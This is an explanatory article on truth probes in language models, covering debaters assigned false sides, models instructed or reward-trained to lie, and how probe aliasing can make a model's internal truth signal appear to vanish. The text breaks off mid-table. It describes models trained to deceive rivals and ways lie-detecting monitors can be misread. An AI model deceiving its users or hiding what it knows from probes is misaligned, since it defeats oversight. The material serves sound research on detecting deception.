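# Internal truth representations in language models that argue assigned false positions

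## Assigned sides and how truth is read from activations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. With the right instructions, it will argue for an answer that it would reject if asked the question directly. The numbers that the network computes while it processes text, called activations, carry information about that text. Researchers have trained simple classifiers, called probes, that can often tell true statements from false ones using activations alone. This raises the question of whether a probe can still recover the true answer while the model argues for the false one, and whether that would change if developers trained the model at length to win for whichever side it was assigned. Such training might remove the information, change its form, or leave it in place but stop it from influencing what the model writes.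 No published experiment appears to have probed debaters before and after such training, so the evidence comes from related cases. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing how a truth probe works and what else it could be responding to.

### One question, argued twice

Suppose a model always answers "Canberra" when users ask whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. In one run, an experimenter instructs it to argue for Canberra against an opponent who defends Sydney. In another run, the experimenter swaps the sides, and the model writes the case for Sydney. The model's weights are the same in both runs, and only a few words of the prompt differ.

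Researchers assign debaters opposing answers because they hope debate can help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a judge who could not answer a question alone might still recognise the better case when each side attacks the other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this idea with assigned sides in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, and for each question they kept the correct answer and the best wrong one. Both debaters could read the story, and their prompts were nearly identical, differing in the answer to defend. They wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and could quote passages, which a tool checked against the story. A judge without access to the story then read the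 transcript and chose an answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, the researchers also swapped the assigned answers and averaged the results when they compared debaters.

Language-model judges chose correctly 76% of the time after a debate and 48% of the time with no help. Human judges reached 88% and 60%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer (the wrong one in half the runs) while the judge asked questions. Accuracy there was 54% for model judges and 78% for humans. Debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Later results are less uniform. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports smaller gains over consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker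 AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference stated in its title.

Whether or not debate with assigned sides works well as supervision, it yields matched arguments for a true and a false answer from one model, which a study of activations needs. It does not by itself show how training changes the model. Khan and colleagues raised persuasiveness mainly by sampling up to 16 candidate arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing, which leaves the debater's weights unchanged.

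Four things in this set-up are easy to confuse. The fact is what is true. The default answer is the one the model gives consistently when no side, role or pressure is present, and it serves as a working proxy for what the model believes. The assigned side is the answer the model is instructed to defend. The text produced is what the model then writes, which usually supports the assigned side but may not.

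| Situation | Fact | Default answer | Assigned side | Text produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | A case for Canberra |
| Second run | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | A case for Sydney |
| Second run, but the debater concedes | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | An admission that it is Canberra |
| A model with a mistaken default | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | A case for Sydney |

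Most debate experiments leave out the case in the last row. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, object that such experiments equate lying with defending the incorrect answer, although a debater that holds the incorrect answer by default is not lying when it defends it. They therefore began by measuring defaults. They put 300 moral and opinion questions to four models, five times each, took each model's most frequent response as its stance, and repeated this with paraphrases. They discarded every question on which any model changed its stance under paraphrase, which left 145. Experimenters thus have to establish a model's default answer, and on about half of these (admittedly contentious) questions at least one model had no default stable enough to use.

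Their results also show that the text is weak evidence of a model's default answer. The models won more often when they defended their prior stance, but a separate model that compared the arguments in pairs rated those written against the prior stance as higher in quality. When the models could choose a side and knew that the judge leaned against their prior stance, they tended to pick the judge's side, so even a side that a model chooses may not be its default answer.

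Carro and colleagues chose questions without a correct answer, so their method does not check answers against facts. For factual questions, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a workable way to check both the correct answer and the model's default answer. Before studying responses in which a model plays a character who denies basic facts, the researchers verified the factual label and confirmed that the model answered correctly under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They took one deterministic answer per question, which is weaker evidence of consistency than repeated sampling with paraphrases would be.

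### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, keeps one vector for every token of its input. At the start the vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to what was there before:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + uₗ

Here xₗ is the vector after layer l and uₗ is the update from that layer. The update comes from an attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model that several of the studies use, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

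Attention in these models only runs backwards, so the vector at the end of a statement is the first where a probe could find information about the whole statement. Every later layer works on the same running sum, so information in the stream at layer 12 is available to layers 13 and beyond, though they may not use it.

### Building a truth probe

Reading truth from a model's activations starts with statements labelled true or false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and used only simple, uncontroversial claims that their models had very probably learned. They excluded cases where a user asks for a wrong answer and the model outputs, for instance, that Paris is in Egypt, which they class as compliance. A debater that defends a false answer on instruction is also complying in this sense, so applying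 a probe trained on such statements to debate takes it beyond the setting it was designed for.

The next choice is which token and layer to read. Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They gave LLaMA-2-13B some labelled examples, then a false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and asked for a verdict. They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. They then copied the residual stream from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded how far the verdict moved towards "TRUE". Copying had a strong effect at the city name, as expected, late in the network at the last token of the prompt, where the model was about to give its verdict, and at the end of the statement and its closing full stop. They read their probes at this last location,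 which can hold a summary of the statement before any verdict is due.

The third step fits a direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write the usual logistic probe as

p(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In this formula, h is the activation vector for a statement, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w is the truth direction to be fitted. An optimiser adjusts w until the formula gives high probabilities to statements labelled "true" and low probabilities to the rest. Most versions penalise large weights, because with thousands of dimensions and perhaps a thousand statements, w would otherwise fit chance patterns in the sample.

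A simpler method needs no optimiser. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average activation of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The two methods can give different directions when another feature, such as topic, varies in the training statements and overlaps with truth in activation space. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from the overlap to separate the training examples cleanly, whereas the difference of means does not. Marks and Tegmark give this as a reason to prefer the difference of means when the aim is to find the direction the model itself uses. Neither method can correct for a feature that never varies in the training data, and the side a model is arguing for never varies in a set of plain statements.

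With either method, the score of a new statement is the dot product s = θ · h (or w · h), which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Subtracting the mean beforehand shifts all scores by the same amount, so it does not change their order.

The most common summary of these scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement outscores a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, so its scores still separate true statements from false ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) points out that flipping the sign of a score with AUROC a gives one with AUROC 1 − a.

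AUROC depends only on order, so it misses a change that moves all scores up or down together. For that, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, calibrate the scores. If m₀ is the mean score of the false statements and m₁ that of the true ones, the calibrated score is

c = (s − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

The average false statement now has a score of 0 and the average true one a score of 1. A falsehood that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 after an intervention has covered three tenths of the distance between the averages. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that chat formatting alone shifts raw scores, so they report contrasts instead. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a difference-of-means probe assigned confident scores even to statements that were neither true nor false. A high score shows only that a statement lies near the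 true examples along one direction.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Imagine a model whose residual stream has two numbers per token instead of thousands. Six statements, with invented activations, suffice to build a probe.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score s | Calibrated score c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perth is in Australia | True | (4, 1) | 9 | 1.6 |
| Lagos is in Nigeria | True | (2, 2) | 6 | 1.0 |
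| Quito is in Ecuador | True | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.4 |
| Oslo is in Peru | False | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.6 |
| Cairo is in Canada | False | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.0 |
| Lima is in Norway | False | (−1, 0) | −2 | −0.6 |

The true activations average (2, 2) and the false ones (0, 1), so the difference of means is θ = (2, 1). The score of "Perth is in Australia" is 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9, and the other scores are computed the same way. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The exception is Quito (3) against Oslo (4). The mean scores are 6 for true statements and 1 for false ones, so c = (s − 1) / 5. The value of c for an individual statement can fall below 0 or above 1, as the table shows.

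The probe can also be applied to the two answers from the debate. If, with no side assigned, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has the activation (2.5, 2) and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has the activation (0.5, 0.5), their calibrated scores are 1.2 and 0.1. If the activations are (2, 1.5) and (1, 1) after the model has written its case for Sydney, the scores are 0.9 and 0.4. Canberra still scores higher, but the false statement's score has risen by 0.3 towards the true region, and the gap between the two scores has fallen by more than half, from 1.1 to 0.5. Studies of role-play and argument differ in which of these three results they report.

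### What the first truth probes established

Marks and Tegmark worked with LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When they plotted the activations of the two larger models along the directions of greatest variation, true and false statements visibly separated. A more telling result was that a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") classified Spanish–English word translations with more than 95% accuracy in the larger models. Numbers and vocabulary share little on the surface, so the probe must have detected something more general than a topic.

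Truth probes probably detect more than how likely a text is, although true sentences are often more probable than false ones. Negated statements help separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, truth and probability correlate at −0.63. On datasets of this kind, probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on probable against improbable text did worse than chance. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from closely related properties such as being commonly believed, because all their statements are uncontroversial.

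Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probe direction affects the model's output. They scaled it to match the shift from the average false statement to the average true one, added it to the activations of false statements, and checked whether the model now labelled them "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated the false statements as it would true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85, while the logistic direction from the same data scored only 0.33, even though the two probes classified about equally well. A direction can therefore separate true from false statements nearly perfectly and still have only a modest effect on what the model says. Awkwardly, a direction fitted to probable and improbable text scored 0.70 in the same test. Marks and Tegmark suggest this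 is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the translation statements they used.

### Truth and grammar

Earlier critics had shown that a probe trained on affirmative statements could fail as soon as someone inserted the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. They took six topics, from city locations to animal classes, and negated every statement. Then they modelled each activation vector a as

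a ≈ μ + τg + τpq

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector q is sensitive to polarity, pointing from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

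In affirmative statements p is always +1, so a difference-of-means probe trained only on them finds the direction g + q (up to scale) and does not separate g from q. After the topic average is subtracted, a negated statement sits at τ(g − q), and its score along g + q is τ(|g|² − |q|²). The probe therefore still works on negated statements if g is longer than q, performs at chance if they are equally long, and scores false negated statements above true ones if q is longer. For example, if g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2), the affirmative statements give the direction (2, 4), on which a true negated statement at (1, −2) scores −6 and a false one at (−1, 2) scores +6. Adding negated statements to the training data cancels q from the difference of means, which becomes (2, 0), and all true statements then score higher than all false ones.

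Real activations behaved much like this. In LLaMA3-8B, the general direction g separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found the same pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 models. They then used g to build a classifier and tested it on short role-play scenes, such as one with an estate agent who knows about termites and has a sales target. It sorted 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths with about 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The test is small, and one author sorted the responses by hand, but it is a first sign that a probe trained on plain statements can work on text a model writes in a role.

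Poulis and colleagues have since shown that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. Bürger and colleagues read layer 12, where the two directions account for similar shares of the truth-related variation. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the polarity-sensitive direction has a share of about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1. Probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 rank negated ones almost perfectly backwards. By the middle layers the general direction dominates, and the same kind of probe transfers well to negated statements. Truth about arithmetic becomes readable only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues also found that instructing the model to judge correctness changes the geometry of the probes. An instruction to defend one side is a stronger intervention, so the layer and direction that work best on bare statements may not be the best ones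 in the middle of a debate.

The problem seen with negation can also arise when a model argues an assigned side. If the probe is trained only on runs in which the model defends what is true, the labels for truth and assigned side always match (a problem known as aliasing), and the probe may track either one.

### When the output and the probe disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examines how often a disagreement between a model's output and a probe on its activations is a case of lying, in which the model outputs something false despite representing the truth internally. The paper compares answers from a query, which ranks the possible answers by the probability the model gives them, with answers from a linear probe trained on the same model to classify question–answer pairs as correct or incorrect. It sorts the disagreements into three kinds.

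- In confabulation, the query gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe is unsure. The activations contain no clear truth for the model to conceal.
- In what they call deception, the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- In heterogeneity, the query does better on some inputs and the probe on others, as one would expect of two imperfect routes to an answer.

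The comparison of probes and queries used GPT2-XL and GPT-J with three question sets. Probes were more accurate throughout, but the margin varied widely. For GPT-J, accuracy was 71.0% with the probe and 50.4% with queries on a dataset of factual assertions, but 62.5% and 61.8% on a set of yes–no questions. Deception-like cases appeared in substantial numbers only on the factual assertions, where the probe also made many errors. On the other sets, most disagreements involved uncertainty in either the probe or the query. On a set of science questions, a weighted average of the two reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone, so the query results must have contained information that the probe did not capture.

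These models are old and small, and Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template for each experiment, so the proportions should not be assumed to hold for current systems. Their distinctions are still applicable. A debater that defends Sydney while its activations clearly represent Canberra as the capital would fall under "deception" on this scheme, although it is following instructions and the judge knows that one side must defend the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues use the label to describe a pattern of confidence and make no claim about intentions. If the model's default answer to a question is unstable, the same debate could produce a disagreement that counts as confabulation. Researchers therefore need to establish the default answer before interpreting a gap between probe and text.

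### Erosion, rotation and decoupling

So far the model's weights have stayed fixed, but training a model to win for assigned sides changes them. A truth probe built before that training may then stop working, for reasons that have quite different implications. The two-dimensional example can illustrate each reason, with the true statements as one cloud of points and the false statements as another.

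Erosion means that the activations for true and false statements have come to overlap so much that no linear probe can separate them, even a new one fitted on all the relevant contexts.

Rotation means the truth is still recoverable, but along a different direction. The clouds of activations for true and false statements remain apart, but they are now separated north to south instead of east to west.

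Decoupling means that the truth can still be read from the model's activations, but what the model says no longer depends on it. The activations for true and false statements form the same two clusters as before, but shifting a statement's activations from one cluster to the other doesn't change the model's answer.

A researcher needs more than one method to tell them apart. A frozen probe is fixed before the model is trained and applied unchanged afterwards. A refitted probe is trained on the model's new activations. An intervention, like the one Marks and Tegmark performed, tests whether changing the activations along the direction changes the model's answers.

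| Change | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Intervention along the refitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Fails | Fails | No usable direction to test |
| Rotation | Weakens or fails | Succeeds | Can still change the answer |
| Decoupling | May succeed | Succeeds | Leaves the answer unchanged |

Rotation is the only one of the three that can be measured with a simple number, the cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Sturgeon and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees, between probes for an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and a version with emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. The shifts they reported were as large or larger when they scored them with the ordinary model's probe, so a frozen probe can still detect such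 shifts after considerable rotation.

Erosion is harder to establish than the table suggests. A flexible enough probe can score well by fitting chance patterns in the data, so a refitted probe's high score does not by itself rule out erosion. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes the standard safeguard, a control task in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomised labels and count only the margin by which the real probe does better. If a linear probe fails, the model may still encode the truth non-linearly, as Liu and colleagues thought likely for part of what their queries drew on.

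Finally, experimenters need to test for decoupling outside the debate. While a model argues for Sydney, its text follows the assigned side by design, so the link between truth and output would be weak even in a model never trained for advocacy. To check for a lasting change, the experimenter would remove the assigned side and ask the question plainly. Evidence of one would be an answer that no longer follows the truth even though a probe can still recover that truth from the model's activations.

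## What truth probes read when a model is told to answer falsely

Telling a model to answer falsely is one of the simplest ways to assign it a false position. The question has a settled answer, the prompt determines which answer the model should give, and the reply is a single word or letter. In this setting, a probe fitted while the model answers honestly often reverses, scoring false statements above true ones when the model is instructed to lie. One explanation is that the lie has replaced the truth in the activations. Another is that the probe was detecting the answer the model was about to give, which was true in every example used for fitting. The results in the early reports of reversal were consistent with both explanations.

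### Scores that reverse

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, prompted LLaMA-2-70b-chat to answer true-false questions either honestly or dishonestly. They kept only statements that the smaller LLaMA-2-7b-chat answered correctly with a probability above 0.85, so that wrong answers were unlikely to come from ignorance. Under several lying prompts, the 70b model answered "False" to almost everything because it tended to put filler words before "True". The researchers therefore wrote the start of the reply themselves ("Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely"). Their best lying prompts then often brought accuracy below 5%, while honest prompts could bring it above 95%. A model can only be wrong that consistently if it distinguishes true statements from false ones.

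They then trained logistic probes to predict whether each statement was true, separately for an honest and a lying prompt. The probes used the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token (vectors of 128 numbers), not the residual stream. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes transferred from one prompt to the other with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23, many still separated true statements from false ones but with the labels reversed, which gave accuracies as low as 10%, and the coefficients of the honest and lying probes pointed in nearly opposite directions.

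Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the estimate, somewhere around layers 19 to 23. When they patched these layers, copying their attention outputs from the honest run into the lying run over the last 25 tokens, accuracy rose from 2% to 63%. Patching only 46 selected heads, 0.9% of all heads in the network, raised it to 83%. In the main comparisons with other prompts and topics, patching the same 46 heads gave accuracies from 37% to 99%. These heads therefore carry something that affects the answer, but the experiment does not identify what it is. Campbell and colleagues list a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit and the answer tokens as candidates for what flips. The attention layers before layer 40 added little or nothing directly to the choice between "True" and "False", so the flip comes well before the model writes its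 answer, but it could still be a flip in the answer the model is preparing.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, studied the residual stream of two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Their prompts told the model to be truthful, told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly, or gave no instruction. Both models followed the deceptive instruction less consistently on negated statements than on plain affirmative ones. Llama's accuracy on affirmative statements fell from 97% under the neutral prompt to 10% under the deceptive one, but on negated statements it fell only to 32%. Gemma's fell to 16% and 44%. Linear probes at the last token before the reply could predict the instructed answer under every prompt. On template-written statements, they did best at around layer 14 in Llama and layer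 21 in Gemma.

These probes decoded the instructed answer, and their accuracy is easy to misread as accuracy about the facts. In the deceptive condition, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the fact, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other if its output is reversed. The result does show that the fact is linearly recoverable when the model is told to lie. It does not show that the same direction encodes the fact under every prompt, since the researchers fitted a new probe for each prompt and report no transfer between them. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps its "factual signal" and that later layers swap the output token, though they add that their probes cannot prove this causally. Another weakness is that they argue from a single boundary that predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. Such a boundary would follow the answer rather than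 the fact, because the two disagree whenever the model is told to lie.

They also analyzed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation vector with a small number of active features out of many thousands. The average features under the truthful and neutral prompts stayed close together throughout the network, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The average features under the deceptive prompt diverged sharply from both between layers 10 and 16 of Llama, and a few features were active almost exclusively under one type of instruction. The residual stream therefore contains information about both the instruction and the statement, and a probe can pick up either.

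### Harmless instructions and harder questions

An instruction can change a truth direction without mentioning lying. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed after "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For simple facts about the locations of cities, probes trained on the two kinds of text were almost at right angles to each other. Probes trained with different wordings of the question were closely aligned, so the presence of a question mattered much more than its phrasing. At some layers, a probe trained on bare statements lost much of its accuracy when the question was present. But with a question in the prompt, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic ranked statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96, whereas without one it transferred poorly.

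The difficulty of the question also matters. A typical statement in one of Poulis and colleagues' sets is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A probe trained on such pairs of cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on expressions with two operations stayed below 0.65 on expressions with three. Poulis and colleagues never asked their models to answer falsely and did not analyse the models' outputs, so these results don't concern deception, but they do give studies of debate a baseline. A probe trained on bare statements should lose some accuracy when the prompt contains a question, and more if the answer depends on several facts from a long story. Some of the loss on a speech for the wrong side would therefore also appear on a speech for the right side, so the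 right-side speech is a necessary control.

### The ally and the rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu designed a game to separate the labels that an instruction to lie normally ties together. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be the model's ally or rival, asks for the value, and supplies a code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1. To play well, the model must tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Each trial uses a new pair of letters in a new order, so no letter consistently stands for either value. This design gives every trial four labels.

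| Label | What it records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The value the game requires the model to report | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | The letter that stands for that value | K | L |
| Emitted answer | The value the model's reply actually encodes | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

In the instructed arm, a line in the system prompt tells an otherwise unchanged model to lie to rivals. In the reward-trained arm, reinforcement learning adjusts a small set of added weights so that the model lies to rivals without such a line. The original reward table gave +1 for a true answer to an ally, −1 for a false answer to an ally, +1.5 for a false answer to a rival, and −2 for a true answer to a rival.

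The probes are logistic classifiers that take as input the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its letter. Jayabahu trained one kind on ally trials only and another on both ally and rival trials, using the secret bit as the label for both, and tested each kind on about 150 held-out rival trials.

The main result comes from a Gemma-2-9B model that reward training had taught to answer falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe fitted on allies alone had an AUROC of 0.006, averaged over three training runs. On the same activations, the probe fitted on both roles had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs. Someone who saw only the first number could easily have concluded that training had taught the model to hide the truth or had removed it.

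### Why the two scores sum to one

The labels explain the figure of 0.006. Let t be the secret bit and a the prescribed answer. On ally trials a always equals t, so fitting a probe to t uses the same data as fitting one to a. Both fits produce the same weights, and hence the same score s for any activation. The fitting data therefore cannot determine whether to call the result a "truth probe" or a "prescribed-answer probe". Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing.

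On rival trials a = 1 − t. Take one random rival trial with t = 1 and call its score s₁, and another with t = 0 and score s₀. Scored as a truth probe, the classifier has

AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

To score the same classifier as a reader of the prescribed answer, the positive examples are now the trials with a = 1, which are exactly those with t = 0:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

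The three possible outcomes (s₁ larger, s₀ larger, a tie) have probabilities that add up to 1, so

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

An ally-fitted probe that scores 0.006 for truth therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The identity holds for any model and layer. Jayabahu checked it on 751 model-layer combinations and found no deviation beyond rounding error, which confirms that the code works but doesn't strengthen the proof.

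The identity does not determine whether a particular probe will follow the truth or the prescribed answer on rival trials. It would still hold for a probe that tracked the secret bit perfectly, scoring 1 for truth and 0 for the prescribed answer. Experiments are needed to find out which one a probe follows, and the results vary.

| Model and source of its behaviour | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe, AUROC for truth | Probe fitted on both roles |
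|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

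Training failed for the models in the last two rows. Both answered allies correctly but gave every rival the same value regardless of the secret bit, so about half of their answers to rivals were false by chance. Their ally-fitted probes did not reverse. An overall deception rate near 50% would have suggested that these models sometimes lied deliberately, and only splitting the rate by the true bit showed that their answer was fixed. The reward table may have contributed to such failures, since a model that lies to everyone still earns 0.25 per trial on average. With a symmetric table, Qwen2.5-14B learned to distinguish allies from rivals.

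Reversal also depends on the layer. In Gemma, the ally-fitted probe works normally up to layer 16 and starts to fail by about layer 24. In one run, its AUROC fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27. Campbell and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a much larger model, with agreement in the earlier layers and opposition in the later ones. Jayabahu reports that Mallen and colleagues had already observed in 2024 that probes fitted on cases where a model answers truthfully usually recover the correct answer from the middle layers, while later layers sometimes match the model's output.

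### Fitting on both kinds of context

The remedy is to train the probe on examples where the true bit and the prescribed answer differ. When rival trials are labelled with the true bit, the direction for the prescribed answer gets every one of them wrong. Adding information about who is asking does not help, because the bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. This pattern is called exclusive-or, and no weighted sum of "prescribed answer" and "ally or rival" can reproduce it. A linear probe that classifies both roles correctly must therefore use something else in the activations that varies with the bit. Bürger and colleagues' remedy for negation has the same logic, and Jayabahu notes that the user's role corresponds to polarity in their account.

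In shallow layers, the probe fitted on both roles has nearly the same direction as the old probe. By the final layer, the cosine between them falls to between 0.53 and 0.59 in four reward-trained models, an angle of 54 to 58 degrees. If the probe fitted on both roles were just the old probe with its sign reversed, the cosine would be −1.

Fitting on both roles used 700 trials, while fitting on allies alone used about 350. No run used equal numbers, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. Jayabahu also did not keep the new probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so it is unknown whether the same probe works well in both roles. The perfect scores do show that the bit was still linearly recoverable in models whose ally-fitted probes had almost completely reversed.

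### Trained and instructed deception

Reward-trained deception at first seemed to look different inside the model from deception on instruction, but the instructed model also played the game less reliably. In the plain version of the game, where the model replies with the digit itself, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on a reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.985 and 0.998 on an instructed one. The instructed model lied to rivals on only 73.5% of trials and answered allies correctly on 90.2%.

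Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of models from Gemma and two sizes of Qwen. Each pair had a trained model and an instructed one, and both answered every ally truthfully and every rival falsely. The probe scored 0.000 for both models in all eight pairs. Three tokens before the answer, its readings were less reversed for the reward-trained models by 0.12 on average, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one in Llama. The large difference seen in Llama did not recur in these models matched for behaviour. None of the matched pairs came from Llama, so the comparison does not explain the difference there, and it does not prove that trained and instructed deception are the same inside a model.

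The same study followed Llama-3.1-8B through three training runs. In every run, the ally-fitted probe at the final layer kept an AUROC of 1.000 while the share of false answers to rivals rose from a few per cent to at least 90%. The AUROC collapsed only as deception became almost universal. In one run, it fell from 0.828 at a deception rate of 95.9% to 0.372 at 96.4%, and eventually to 0.000. Throughout, probes in the middle of the network classified the bit on rival trials with at least 86% accuracy, and in the run above they were 100% accurate at all 41 checkpoints. The final-layer results alone would have suggested that the truth vanished within a few checkpoints, although the middle-layer probes showed no corresponding loss.

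How often a model lies does not by itself predict the reversal. One instructed Mistral model lied to every rival and still had a score of 0.970, but it answered allies truthfully only 53% of the time, so it did not reliably distinguish between allies and rivals. Among recorded models that were truthful to at least 98% of allies and false to at least 99% of rivals, every final-layer score was 0.056 or lower. Jayabahu presents this as an observation about these runs, not a law, and does not claim that aliasing explains other reports of probes losing accuracy during reinforcement learning, where the labels and tasks are different.

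### Frozen and refitted probes

Aliasing is a bigger problem when a researcher fits a new probe for every condition. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals, ranging from a suggestion to consider whether revealing the value is wise to a demand to lie on every rival request, and tested them all on Llama-3.1-8B with the same weights. When he refitted an ally-only probe for each version, its AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When he fitted one such probe under a reference version and applied it unchanged to the other 14, the range was 0.875 to 1.000, with no reversals.

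The refitted and frozen probes differed most under the most forceful instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so the usual validation did not reveal this gap. How often the model lied does not explain the spread in the refitted probes' scores. Two versions of the instruction produced lies on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

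The instructions did change the activations to some degree. From layer 16 onwards, all 14 alternative versions moved activations further from the reference on rival trials than on ally trials. A refitted probe's score reflects both these changes and changes in the classifier itself, and the score alone cannot separate the two. However, the frozen probe was also fitted only on allies, so its labels did not guarantee that it would score well on rival trials, as it did here. Jayabahu did not try other reference versions, and his records of how the saved probes were fitted are incomplete.

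A frozen probe can also fail when the information is intact. Jayabahu fitted a direction on both roles in the ordinary game. Its score fell to 0.282 in a variant where the model had to work out the bit, although new probes reached 1.000 there by layer 24.

The choice of probe also matters when testing a debater for erosion or rotation. Suppose an experimenter trains a model to win debates and refits a truth probe at each checkpoint, using only speeches for the correct side. The probe's score on wrong-side speeches could drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 just because the optimiser settled on the other of two readings that correct-side speeches can't distinguish. A probe's failure is evidence of erosion only if the probe was refitted on speeches for both sides.

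### The same ambiguity in a debate

To apply this to debate, suppose an experimenter appends a candidate answer to each speech about the capital of Australia and reads the activation at the end of the answer. Each reading has two labels, one for whether the answer is true and one for whether the speech defended it.

| Speech | Statement scored | True? | Defended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Canberra | Canberra is the capital | Yes | Yes |
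| For Canberra | Sydney is the capital | No | No |
| For Sydney | Canberra is the capital | Yes | No |
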